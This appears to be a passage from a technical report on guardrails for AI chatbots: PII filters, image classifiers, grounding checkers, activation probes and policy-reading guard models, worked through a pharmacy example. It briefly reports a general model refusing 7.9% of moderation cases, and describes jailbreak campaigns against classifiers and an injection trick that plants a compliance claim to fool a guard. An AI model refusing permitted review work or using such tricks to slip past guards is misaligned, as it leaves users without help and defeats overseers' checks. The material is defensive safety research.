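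| "M. K. had this trouble too" | Forbidden | 0.35 | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| "Our pharmacist, Alan Reed, can advise you" | Permitted | 0.71 | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| "Barker's cough syrup is out of stock" | Permitted | 0.44 | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| "Take the tablets with water" | Permitted | 0.02 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A threshold of 0.3 gives no false negatives and two false positives. A threshold of 0.5 gives one of each, and 0.8 gives two false negatives and no false positives. No threshold classifies all six correctly, because the pharmacist's name scores higher than two of the leaks.

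Developers often decide how many false positives they can tolerate and set the threshold accordingly. Hsu and Berlin ran each detector on 100,000 real chatbot conversations and set its thresholds to keep false positives within a fixed limit. A limit of 0.1%, for example, would allow a detector to wrongly flag 100 conversations. At these thresholds, their model had higher recall than three larger detectors in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels and in 9 of 14 under the benchmarks' original labels. The original labels are the fairer test, since the other detectors' developers had never seen the Cisco definitions.

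### Personal data

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds personal data in text. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), it marks eight kinds of item: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, dates, web addresses, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them at a time, so it can run on a laptop.

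For every token (a word or piece of a word), Privacy Filter produces 33 scores. One is for ordinary text, and each of the eight kinds of item has four more, for a token that begins the item, continues it, ends it or makes up the whole of it. A search procedure then picks the best-scoring valid sequence of labels, so a name, for example, can't end before it begins. Users can adjust the search to mark more or less text, much like moving a threshold.

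On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six languages, Privacy Filter has an F1 score of 0.960. OpenAI also reports 0.974, after excluding about 10,000 items that the filter had marked but the benchmark's labels had apparently missed. Reviewing only a model's apparent errors can only raise its score, so 0.960 is the safer figure to quote.

Privacy Filter's F1 was much lower, at 0.545, on SPY, a synthetic collection of medical consultations and legal questions. Many of its "errors" arose because SPY counts only information about the person asking, while Privacy Filter also marks the names of other people. After OpenAI trained the filter further on a tenth of SPY's training examples, F1 rose to 0.962. A pharmacy whose policy differs from OpenAI's would also need to retrain the filter, because users cannot change the label definitions when they run it.

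Detection also depends on the surrounding words. In OpenAI's tests, the filter found 91.9% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before them, 57.4% when the phrase came just after, and 31.8% when there was no such phrase.

Comparisons between detectors are hard to interpret for the same reason. *PIIBench* (2026) combines ten datasets with 48 kinds of personal data, and all eight published systems tested on it scored below an F1 of 0.14, largely because each covers only a small fraction of the 48. The rules for marking an item can also change the result. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports an F1 of 85.2% for one model's raw output on names, but 60.6% after software mapped its labels and merged neighbouring pieces. A compact model from the GLiNER Guard family scored 75.7% after the same processing.

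### Images that are on no list

Hash matching recognises only files that somebody has already listed, and slightly altered copies of them. *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a classifier for child sexual abuse material that works on previously unseen images. The classifier scores each image on visible signs of abuse, so it could score an image that a model had just produced. According to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, a separate signal indicates whether the image may be AI-generated.

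In early tests, the new classifier flagged 48% fewer images for review than OpenAI's existing tool and found roughly the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also said that the images the new classifier flagged were about twice as likely to be abusive, which is the same finding stated another way. If the existing tool flags 1,000 images, of which *A* are abusive, and the new classifier flags 520 and finds the same *A*, the share of flagged images that are abusive rises from *A*/1,000 to *A*/520, an increase by a factor of 1,000/520, or 1.92.

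UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* instead describes a 48% fall in false flags. This fits the reported doubling less well, because if 375 of the 1,000 flagged images were abusive, cutting the 625 false flags by 48% would leave 325, and the abusive share would rise only from 37.5% to 54%.

The most direct measurement comes from a test on production images, in which human reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's alerts as new abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. None of these figures measures how many abusive images the classifier misses. Finding as many as the existing tool is reassuring only if that tool was finding most of them. OpenAI also did the testing itself or with partners.

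The scores rank images so that human reviewers can start with those most likely to be abusive. OpenAI says people must still check the results, which makes sense when more than a quarter of alerts are wrong and users could be reported to the police. Ranking would be less useful for the pharmacy's chatbot, because its filter has to decide within seconds whether a customer sees a reply.

Hash matching is still useful alongside the new classifier. In September 2025 OpenAI was using hashes to find known material and a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for new material. Its guidance for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, also lists both kinds of tool.

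### Support from a source document

Another common task is to check whether a document, such as a product label that the pharmacy's assistant has retrieved, supports a claim. *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as grounded if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true "according to" the document, and as ungrounded if the document contradicts it or doesn't settle whether it is true. The paper's classifier takes a document and a claim and returns a score between 0 and 1. Here a high score means the claim is supported, so the guardrail flags claims that score below the threshold.

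Collecting enough realistic examples for this task is difficult. Lei and colleagues found that 71% of the synthetic claims used to train an earlier checker, MiniCheck, depended on a single fact from the document. Among claims that language models had actually written, 43% to 51% did, depending on the task, and the rest combined two or more facts. To produce harder examples, Lei and colleagues had GPT-4o extract facts from a document as links between two things. Software then picked a chain of three or four links, and GPT-4o wrote a claim that needed all of them, which gave a supported example. GPT-4o then removed one link from the document, so the same claim became an unsupported example.

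For example, if a leaflet says that a tablet contains ibuprofen and that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, it supports the claim that the tablet can irritate the stomach. Deleting the sentence about what the tablet contains leaves that claim unsupported. The method doesn't need a language model to judge each claim, but a label will be wrong if the document repeats the deleted fact elsewhere.

Researchers usually measure these checkers by balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as

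½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)).

Here TP is the number of supported claims that the checker accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of unsupported claims that it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. Random guessing scores 50%. In the same paper, MiniCheck-7B, a version with seven billion parameters, averages 77.4% over the eleven datasets of the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. Its scores on individual datasets range from 88.0% down to 59.2% on ExpertQA, which consists of long answers to specialist questions.

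More recent systems are only slightly better. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that by November 2026 "decision models" held the top five places on the public leaderboard. These models answer any yes-or-no question with a probability, so they are not narrow models. The best of them averaged 79.5%, and none exceeded 61% on ExpertQA. The paper's own system, which combines three models, scored about the same.

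The average also doesn't show which errors a checker makes. Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial decision models separately. Each accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones, so a filter with those error rates would pass about a third of unsupported claims.

Long texts create further problems. FactCG cuts a document into pieces of up to about 550 tokens, scores the claim against each piece and keeps the highest score, so a claim that combines facts from two distant pieces may not be fully supported by either. The small detector in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) is designed for long inputs and runs twenty times faster than GPT-4o, but its balanced accuracy is only 67.2%.

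Long answers also contain more claims that the checker might get wrong. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun and Semmar, 2026) describes a system that splits an answer into separate claims and flags the whole answer if it finds with confidence that the source contradicts any of them. Suppose instead that a checker flagged an answer whenever it rejected any claim. If it wrongly rejected 11% of supported claims and its errors were independent, it would flag 69% of answers consisting of ten supported claims. Requiring a confident contradiction makes such false alarms less likely, but it may also let through claims that the source doesn't mention.

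### Linear probes

A linear probe reuses calculations that the guarded model made while reading the prompt and writing its reply, whereas the classifiers described so far process a text from scratch. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe developed at Anthropic to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

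As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activations, for every token. Let *ψ*<sub>t</sub> be the activations from all the layers at token *t*, joined into one long list. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

*z*<sub>t</sub> = *W* · *ψ*<sub>t</sub> + *b*.

The sigmoid function σ converts this total into a probability between 0 and 1 that the exchange is harmful:

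*p*<sub>t</sub> = σ(*z*<sub>t</sub>) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*<sub>t</sub></sup>).

In a made-up example with three activations, *ψ* is (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), *W* is (1.2, 0.4, 0.9) and *b* is −1.5. The total is 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*, so the guarded model doesn't change.

A single odd token can produce a very high total, so Cunningham and colleagues smooth the totals during training by averaging each one with the 15 before it. If fifteen tokens each have a total of −4 and one has a total of 6, the average is −3.4, which gives a probability of 0.03 instead of the 0.998 that the odd token alone would give. Once the probe is in use, it keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, so that the software has to store only one number between tokens.

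The labels cause another difficulty. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a verdict at every token so that it can stop a reply partway through. Two replies may begin with the same harmless paragraph and only later diverge, one into dangerous instructions and the other into a history lesson. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, since half of its labels are "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most suspicious tokens the most weight in the loss. If *m*<sub>t</sub> is the smoothed total at token *t*, its weight is

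*w*<sub>t</sub> = e<sup>*m*<sub>t</sub>/τ</sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>*m*<sub>k</sub>/τ</sup>,

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens. The loss for the exchange is the weighted sum of the losses at each token. A small value of τ concentrates the weight on the most suspicious tokens, and a large one spreads it evenly. The researchers used τ = 1. The next table works this out for an invented reply with only three scored positions.

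| Position | Smoothed total | Weight | Loss if labelled harmful | Loss if labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | −4 | 0.0025 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Middle | −4 | 0.0025 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| End | 2 | 0.995 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Weighted loss | | | 0.15 | 2.12 |
| Plain average | | | 2.72 | 0.72 |

If the reply is harmful, the probe is correct to flag only the end, and the weighted loss is small. A plain average would penalise it heavily for not flagging the harmless opening. If the whole reply is harmless, the weighted loss penalises the false alarm at the end almost three times as much as the average does. This suits a filter that runs while the model is writing, because one false alarm is enough to cut off the reply.

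Probes need very little compute. In their comparison, Cunningham and colleagues assume that the guarded model, Gemma 3 27B, has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The comparison leaves out the compute used to produce the activations, which is reasonable because the guarded model produces them anyway.

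Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain weapons information. They set its threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a separate classifier built from the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that used fewer layers or were trained without the smoothing and the weighting did worse. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did. The attacks were recorded in advance, so attackers could not adapt them to the probe. In Anthropic's production system, the probe works together with another classifier.

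A probe might not count as a narrow model. It has one weight per activation, about 188,000 in the Gemma example, and the weights are useful only because a foundation model with billions of parameters has already processed the text. They won't work with a different model's activations, and developers would probably have to retrain them after any substantial change to the guarded model. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the model's activations, so it can't build a probe.

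A probe is a narrow model, though, if guardrails are classified by where the verdict comes from. Its weights are trained for one task, and correcting a mistake requires new examples because there is no written policy to reword. It also fits the Data61 definition of a guardrail better than VLM-Guard does, because it only reads the guarded model's activations and its score can determine whether the text reaches the user.

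### A detector on the pharmacy's draft

If the pharmacy ran Privacy Filter on the draft reply, it would probably mark "Maria Keller" as a private person's name, and ordinary code could then delete the name or withhold the reply. The Cisco detector would not help here, because its twelve categories don't include names.

Privacy Filter can't determine whether the name belongs to the customer who is asking. If Keller herself were signed in, the policy would permit the same two words. More training on reply texts wouldn't solve this problem, because the answer depends on the account, which the filter never receives. The pharmacy could use code to compare each marked name with the name on the account and a list of staff, although this check could fail if two customers share a name.

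The filter also has no category for health information. If the draft said "the lady who collected her insulin just before you" instead of naming Keller, the filter would find nothing to mark, even though the customer might know who that was. The filter is not meant to check the recommendation of twelve tablets or the assurance that they are safe.

A source-support checker would be the better tool for those two faults, since the label lists a maximum of eight and doesn't describe twelve as safe. But it would probably accept the sentence about Keller. The faulty search had returned her order along with the label, so the retrieved documents fully support the claim that she bought the same tablets last week.

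## Guardrails built on foundation models

The pharmacy could also give its policy and the whole draft to a guard model and ask whether the draft breaks the policy. Because the guard model reads the sentences together, it can check the phrase "perfectly safe" against the dose recommended just before it.

According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the developer puts the policy in the system prompt and the content to judge in the user message. For the pharmacy, that content would be the customer's question and the draft reply. The guard answers in the format the policy specifies. This can be a single digit, where 1 means a violation, or a longer record with the category, the numbers of the violated rules, a confidence level and a sentence or two of reasons.

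### Three kinds of guard model

Some developers build a guard just by giving a general model their policy and asking for a verdict, which requires no training examples. But the model may refuse to discuss the material it is supposed to judge. In *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations on sensitive subjects, GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of cases, while the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard refused 0.5%.

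Other guards have a fixed list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard established this approach in 2023, and Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard followed it. Every customer gets the same definitions of the harms but can adjust how they are applied. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode and a loose one, and *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets each request select the categories to check and set a threshold between 0 and 1. These settings can't add a rule that the list lacks, such as a pharmacy's rule about doses.

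A third kind of guard reads any policy the developer supplies at run time. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a free model of this kind in two sizes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends this approach over a trained classifier when harms change quickly, the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, examples are scarce, or a good explanation matters more than speed.

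In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how well a fixed-list guard enforces somebody else's rules. Their test set has 1,000 records, mostly of AI agents at work, with policies of up to 100 rules. Whether an agent may send a particular document, for instance, depends on the policy. The four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard caught 27.4% of violations in this set and 1.9% in DynaBench, an older benchmark of user-written rules.

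Feng and colleagues then trained the same model to read policies. Its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 89.3% on their own test and from 51.6% to 71.8% on DynaBench. DynaGuard-8B, which was released with DynaBench, scored 80.1% on DynaBench and 64.1% on Feng and colleagues' newer test. Each guard did better on the benchmark its own developers had built, so a claim that a guard can follow "any policy" needs to be checked against the customer's own policy.

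A specialised guard is not clearly better than a prompted general model. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), one test supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, against 32.5% for the model OpenAI fine-tuned to make it. GPT-5-thinking, a general model, scored 43.2% with prompting alone. On ToxicChat, a public set of user messages, GPT-5-thinking was slightly ahead.

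### From a verdict to a score

A language model chooses its next token by giving every possible token a number called a logit. If a guard answers "unsafe" or "safe", software can compare those two words as PL-Guard compares "True" and "False", using their logits *z*<sub>U</sub> and *z*<sub>S</sub>:

*p*(unsafe) = e<sup>*z*<sub>U</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*z*<sub>U</sub></sup> + e<sup>*z*<sub>S</sub></sup>).

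Suppose the guard assigns the pharmacy's draft a logit of 1.2 for "unsafe" and 0.2 for "safe". Since e<sup>1.2</sup> is about 3.32 and e<sup>0.2</sup> about 1.22, the probability of "unsafe" is 3.32 / 4.54, or about 0.73. The guardrail would block the draft at a threshold of 0.5 but pass it at 0.8. The probability depends only on the difference between the logits, so 5.2 and 4.2 would also give 0.73. To reach 0.8, the difference would have to be about 1.39.

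The formula leaves out every other token. If the guard were about to begin its answer with "I", the two words might share only 3% of the probability, and the formula would still return 0.73. Developers therefore need to check that the guard answers in the expected format. They also shouldn't read 0.73 as a 73% chance of a violation unless tests show that about 73% of drafts with that score are violations.

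Several companies now sell decision models, which return such probabilities without writing any text. According to Abnormal's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, these models often read a text and all the questions about it in a single pass, so answering takes about as much computation as reading the input. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, a guide written with Hamel Husain, Saha (2026) observes that people often leave the threshold at 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task.

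The choice of threshold can determine whether a model is usable. Abnormal, which sells email security, tested 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails and measured how many attacks each caught when 99% of the emails it flagged were attacks. Every open model that Abnormal ran on its own machines caught only a small fraction. OpenAI's Decisions API caught most of the attacks that a much more expensive language model caught. Results might differ for a filter on chatbot replies. Red Hat's *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares one decision model, Jev, with the company's own guardrails on safety, cost and speed. Both tests were run by vendors, so the pharmacy would do better to run a trial on its own drafts.

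Scores are less useful when the guard writes out its reasoning before its verdict, because the reasoning often determines the verdict and leaves its probability close to 0 or 1. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 then changes very few verdicts. The "confidence" field in OpenAI's guide doesn't solve this, because it holds a word the model writes, such as "high", rather than a probability.

### What written reasoning adds and costs

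A guard's written reasons can help a moderator understand its verdict and help a developer find a badly worded rule. They make verdicts more accurate in some cases but not in others. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard developed at the bank Capital One, unrelated to the guard of the same name by Feng and colleagues. The paper compares it with the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard on six sets of prompts.

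| Guard and setting | Average F1 | Tokens written | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 90.5% | 199 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 90.0% | 570 | 22.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 82.0% | 1,600 | 63.0 |
| Capital One's guard, no reasoning | 89.3% | 116 | 2.6 |
| Capital One's guard, reasoning on every rule | 89.7% | 1,069 | 11.6 |
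| Capital One's guard, reasoning on chosen rules | 90.3% | 669 | 7.5 |

Eight times as much text made gpt-oss-safeguard worse. Capital One's guard gained 0.4 points from reasoning on every rule and took more than four times as long. (The tests covered users' prompts, not models' replies, and the researchers ran them on four graphics processors.)

One explanation for such small gains is that reasoning makes almost as many verdicts wrong as it corrects. While training their guard, Kazemi Rad and colleagues also obtained a verdict without reasoning whenever the guard chose to reason. By the end of training, reasoning had corrected about 23% of these verdicts and turned about 17% from right to wrong, a net gain of about six percentage points. For a second model, the figures were 20% and 18%.

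Reasoning helps mainly in difficult cases. Kazemi Rad and colleagues judged how hard a rule was for a given prompt by how much three models agreed on the verdict. In two earlier stages of their guard's development, reasoning raised F1 on hard cases by seven to nine points but hardly changed it on easy ones. The finished guard therefore predicts which rules will be hard and writes reasons only for those. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting made little difference when the rules were independent, but helped considerably when they interacted or used unfamiliar concepts.

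OpenAI cautions that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was asked to apply. A moderator can check a cited rule number against the policy, but cannot confirm that the written reasons produced the verdict. Kazemi Rad and colleagues add that attackers could study the reasons to learn a guard's limits. That is a good argument for showing them to moderators but not to the user whose request the guard blocked.

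### Long policies

A guard that takes its policy as input at run time must process the whole policy for every case. According to OpenAI's guide, gpt-oss-safeguard can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but the suggested best range is 400 to 600. Each additional policy in the prompt slightly reduces accuracy.

SafePyramid measures the problem more directly. Zhang and colleagues wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, so one rule may cancel or tighten another, and has about 29 rules in all. The third has about 33 rules and expresses a similar structure in invented concepts that could not have appeared in any model's training data. The guard must name exactly the rules that the conversation breaks. The table gives the percentage of conversations for which it did so, first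 with the whole policy in one prompt and then with one rule at a time.

| Guard | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

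The specialised guard did far worse than GPT-5.5 when it had to apply a whole policy with exceptions, but most of the gap closed when it judged each rule separately. Judging rules separately takes about 29 calls per conversation instead of one, and someone first has to attach the relevant exceptions to each rule, as Zhang and colleagues did.

These scores understate how well the guards would perform in many products. The average conversation breaks five to seven rules, so a guard that only has to block or pass could miss several of them and still block correctly. The types of error are more worrying than the scores. Models often matched a phrase in the conversation to a rule without checking who had said it or whether it was negated. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had denied or attributed to somebody else as the chatbot's own. A guard that made this mistake would block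 the pharmacy's warning about an overdose.

*LPG*, short for Latent Policy Guardrail, tries to keep the benefit of reasoning over a long policy without the delay. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, start from the way a model normally reasons. At each step it turns its activations into a token and then reads that token back as its next input, which takes one pass through the model per token. LPG skips the token. If *h*<sub>t</sub> is the last layer's activations at step *t*, a small trained function converts them directly into the next input:

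*e*<sub>t+1</sub> = Proj(*h*<sub>t</sub>).

The guard takes four such steps to work out what the user wants and six to identify the relevant rules. It then writes a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". During training, LPG learned to approximate the activations of a model that wrote out its reasoning in full.

LPG has four billion parameters and averaged 84.5% accuracy on two benchmarks, taking 748 milliseconds per case. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a general model that writes out its reasoning, averaged 71.1% and took 8,383 milliseconds. LPG scored 96.9% on GuardSet-X but 72.2% on an altered version of DynaBench, where policies have about 14 rules on average and as many as 91. LPG's training data included other examples from GuardSet-X, which probably accounts for much of its lead there. DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8% on DynaBench, and both it and LPG were trained on examples similar to that benchmark's.

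The ten hidden steps seem to help. Without them, LPG scored 68.1% on the altered DynaBench. A version that wrote out its reasoning scored about 73.1% but took almost five times as long as LPG with the hidden steps, which achieved about four fifths of that gain. However, a moderator can see which rule LPG cited but can't read the reasoning that led to it, because each hidden step is a list of numbers.

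### Verdicts that change

Li and colleagues reordered the rules for GuardSet-X and found that the order often affected the verdict, which it shouldn't unless the policy gives some rules precedence by position. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% with the original order to an average of 74.2% with the rules shuffled. Verdict consistency across orderings averaged 79.6% for Qwen3-4B and 89.1% for the version that reasons before giving a verdict.

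In another test, researchers deleted only the rule that each case broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" 64% of the time, and its reasoning version did so 82% of the time. DynaGuard-8B, the only specialised guard in this test, switched 36% of the time. Its verdicts apparently often rested on a general impression of harm, so if a pharmacy relaxed a rule, the guard might still enforce the old one.

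Li and colleagues applied these findings by shuffling the rules in LPG's training data and varying which ones appeared. Feng and colleagues also trained their guard on reordered policies and on small changes to permissions. This is a sensible remedy, but LPG beat DynaGuard-8B by just 0.4 points on the version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, which suggests that the remedy has helped only a little.

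Sampling can also make a guard give different verdicts on identical input. When Li and colleagues repeated their tests 15 times, the margins of error on the scores were at most 1.34 percentage points. Individual verdicts can still vary when the average is steady, because a draft that switches from "safe" to "unsafe" can cancel out one that switches the other way. Developers can remove most of this variation by always taking the most likely token or by reading the score from the logits, but neither method makes a guard less sensitive to how the policy is worded.

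### Delay and cost

Even at low effort, gpt-oss-safeguard takes eight seconds, which would be a long wait for a customer with a simple question. The larger version has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them at a time. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, it fits on one H100, an expensive NVIDIA data-centre processor. OpenAI reports that in some recent launches up to 16% of total computing power went to safety reasoning.

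OpenAI reduces the burden by using small classifiers to select the content that needs closer review and, in some cases, by running the guard while the user is already reading. The second approach suits a platform that can remove a post a minute later, but it is less suitable for the pharmacy, where the customer may have read "twelve a day" before the guard finishes checking.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform its guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard. The guard model's main advantage is that the pharmacy could deploy it the same afternoon, without collecting those examples, and change the policy the next day.

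### Blind spots shared with the guarded model

A guard model may have learned the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant recommends a dangerous dose in one reply out of 1,000, and the guard misses 10% of dangerous doses. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous dose gets past the guard in one reply out of 10,000. But if the assistant's dangerous doses come from a wrong figure in its training data, and the guard learned from the same data, the guard could miss all of them and the rate would stay at one in 1,000.

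There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. The closest result is from SafePyramid, where general models from ten developers all did worse as the policies became more complicated. This shows that the same kinds of policy are difficult for all of them, but not that they fail on the same conversations. Using a guard from a different developer is a reasonable precaution, though its training data may overlap heavily with the assistant's. Writing the correct dose into the policy is safer, because the guard then doesn't depend on its training data for it.

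Both models can also mistake text they are reading for an instruction. A customer might ask the assistant to end its reply with "this message complies with all policies", hoping the guard will accept the claim. OpenAI tested a similar trick, in which a user tries to make the model write a phrase that the system prompt forbids. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 51.2% of the time, while the model it was fine-tuned from resisted 63.9% of the time. OpenAI ran this test in ordinary chat, which is not the guard's intended use, so the figures may not apply to classification. Feng and colleagues try to limit the problem by marking off the text being judged and telling the guard to treat any instructions inside it as evidence.

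### The pharmacy's reassurance under two policies

Suppose the pharmacy's first policy is "Replies must not give false reassurance about medicines." Applying this policy requires knowing whether twelve tablets a day is safe, and the guard can't get that from the question or the draft.

A second policy reads: "A reply violates this policy if it presents as safe a daily amount above the label's maximum. For this painkiller the maximum is eight tablets in 24 hours. A reply that warns against an amount does not violate this policy." With this policy, the guard only has to find the amount, compare it with eight and decide whether the reply presents it as safe. The table gives invented probabilities of "unsafe" for three drafts.

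| Draft | Correct action | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take twelve a day. This amount is perfectly safe." | Block | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| "Take six a day. This amount is perfectly safe." | Pass | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| "Twelve a day is an overdose. Call a doctor." | Pass | 0.35 | 0.06 |

With the first policy, only a threshold between 0.58 and 0.73 gets all three right, and the pharmacy could find one only by testing. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 works with the second policy.

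The second policy follows OpenAI's advice to say what is allowed as well as what is forbidden, and to avoid words such as "generally". But the policy covers only one product. A pharmacy that sells thousands of medicines can't put each one's maximum into the prompt without making the policy far too long, so its software would have to look up the right label and insert the figure for each reply.

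## How fine-tuning and stored knowledge support a guard model

A guard model can use a knowledge base to look up the right label for each reply. Data61's 2023 architecture also lets developers fine-tune the guard, but the paper describing it, *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), doesn't compare the two approaches.

Fine-tuning trains the guard on examples of correct verdicts under a policy. This stores the policy in the guard's weights, where people can't read it or change one rule at a time. With lookup, the policy or the cases that illustrate it stay outside the weights, where people can edit them, and software fetches the relevant parts for each verdict.

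The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard is an exception because OpenAI fine-tuned it to read its policy from the prompt. The choice between fine-tuning and lookup matters most when developers want a guard to enforce a particular policy.

### Training on examples written from rules

Anthropic developed a way to fine-tune guards without collecting harmful examples by hand. The method, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), was meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards on nearly every forbidden question in a subject.

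The method starts with a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is forbidden and permitted. In the published example, the forbidden side covers acquiring, producing and weaponising certain chemicals. The permitted side is much longer and includes the chemistry of cooking, fireworks and common medicines. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this guard was meant to catch only chemical weapons.

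A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. The researchers add ordinary conversations as further harmless examples. Finally, they fine-tune one guard for prompts and another for outputs.

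Like Anthropic's later linear probe, the output guard gives a probability of harm at every token. Once it has stopped a reply, a lower probability later on makes no difference, and the training takes this into account. If *s*<sub>t</sub> is the guard's probability at token *t*, training compares the label with

*p*<sub>t</sub> = (1 − ω) · *s*<sub>t</sub> + ω · max(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>t</sub>).

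The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. Suppose a harmless reply has probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 at three tokens. At the start of training, *p* at the third token is 0.2, which gives a loss of 0.22. Once ω reaches 1, *p* is 0.7 and the loss is 1.20, because the alarm at the second token would already have cut off the reply. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, since only the highest-scoring token would affect the parameters.

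Sharma and colleagues built two systems with this method. The first was a prototype so strict that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of 3,000 hours or more attacking it. No report contained answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

The second system was more practical. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. Refusals of automated jailbreaks, including unfamiliar kinds, rose from 14% to over 95%. In about 10,000 attempts, 117 replies revealed harmful information before the output guard stopped them.

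On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the guards raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They increased computation by an estimated 23.7%. Anthropic later improved on both figures with a 2026 system that, according to Cunningham and colleagues, flagged only 0.05% of production traffic and needed much less computation.

The 2025 results also support fine-tuning over prompting, at least for a stable policy. Sharma and colleagues prompted the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do the same job, using 32 examples in one version and written reasoning in another. The fine-tuned Haiku guards stopped more jailbreaks, added fewer refusals and cost less than any prompted version.

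### A library of labelled examples

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Class-RAG, which CaseLaw later outperformed, on prompts for image generators. Class-RAG's main library holds 3,484 safe prompts and 3,566 unsafe ones, each stored with its label, its embedding and a short explanation of the label.

When a new prompt arrives, software computes its embedding and retrieves the two nearest safe entries and the two nearest unsafe ones. A fine-tuned language model with eight billion parameters then reads the new prompt alongside these four entries. The probability it gives to "unsafe" as its first token is the score. (In CaseLaw, the retrieved cases vote directly.)

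If a harmful prompt gets through, developers can add it to the unsafe library with a few variations. Chen and colleagues estimate that this fix takes effect within minutes to hours, compared with several days to weeks for retraining. Their model took less than 3.5 hours of GPU time to fine-tune, so most of the retraining time presumably goes to collecting examples, labelling them and testing the result.

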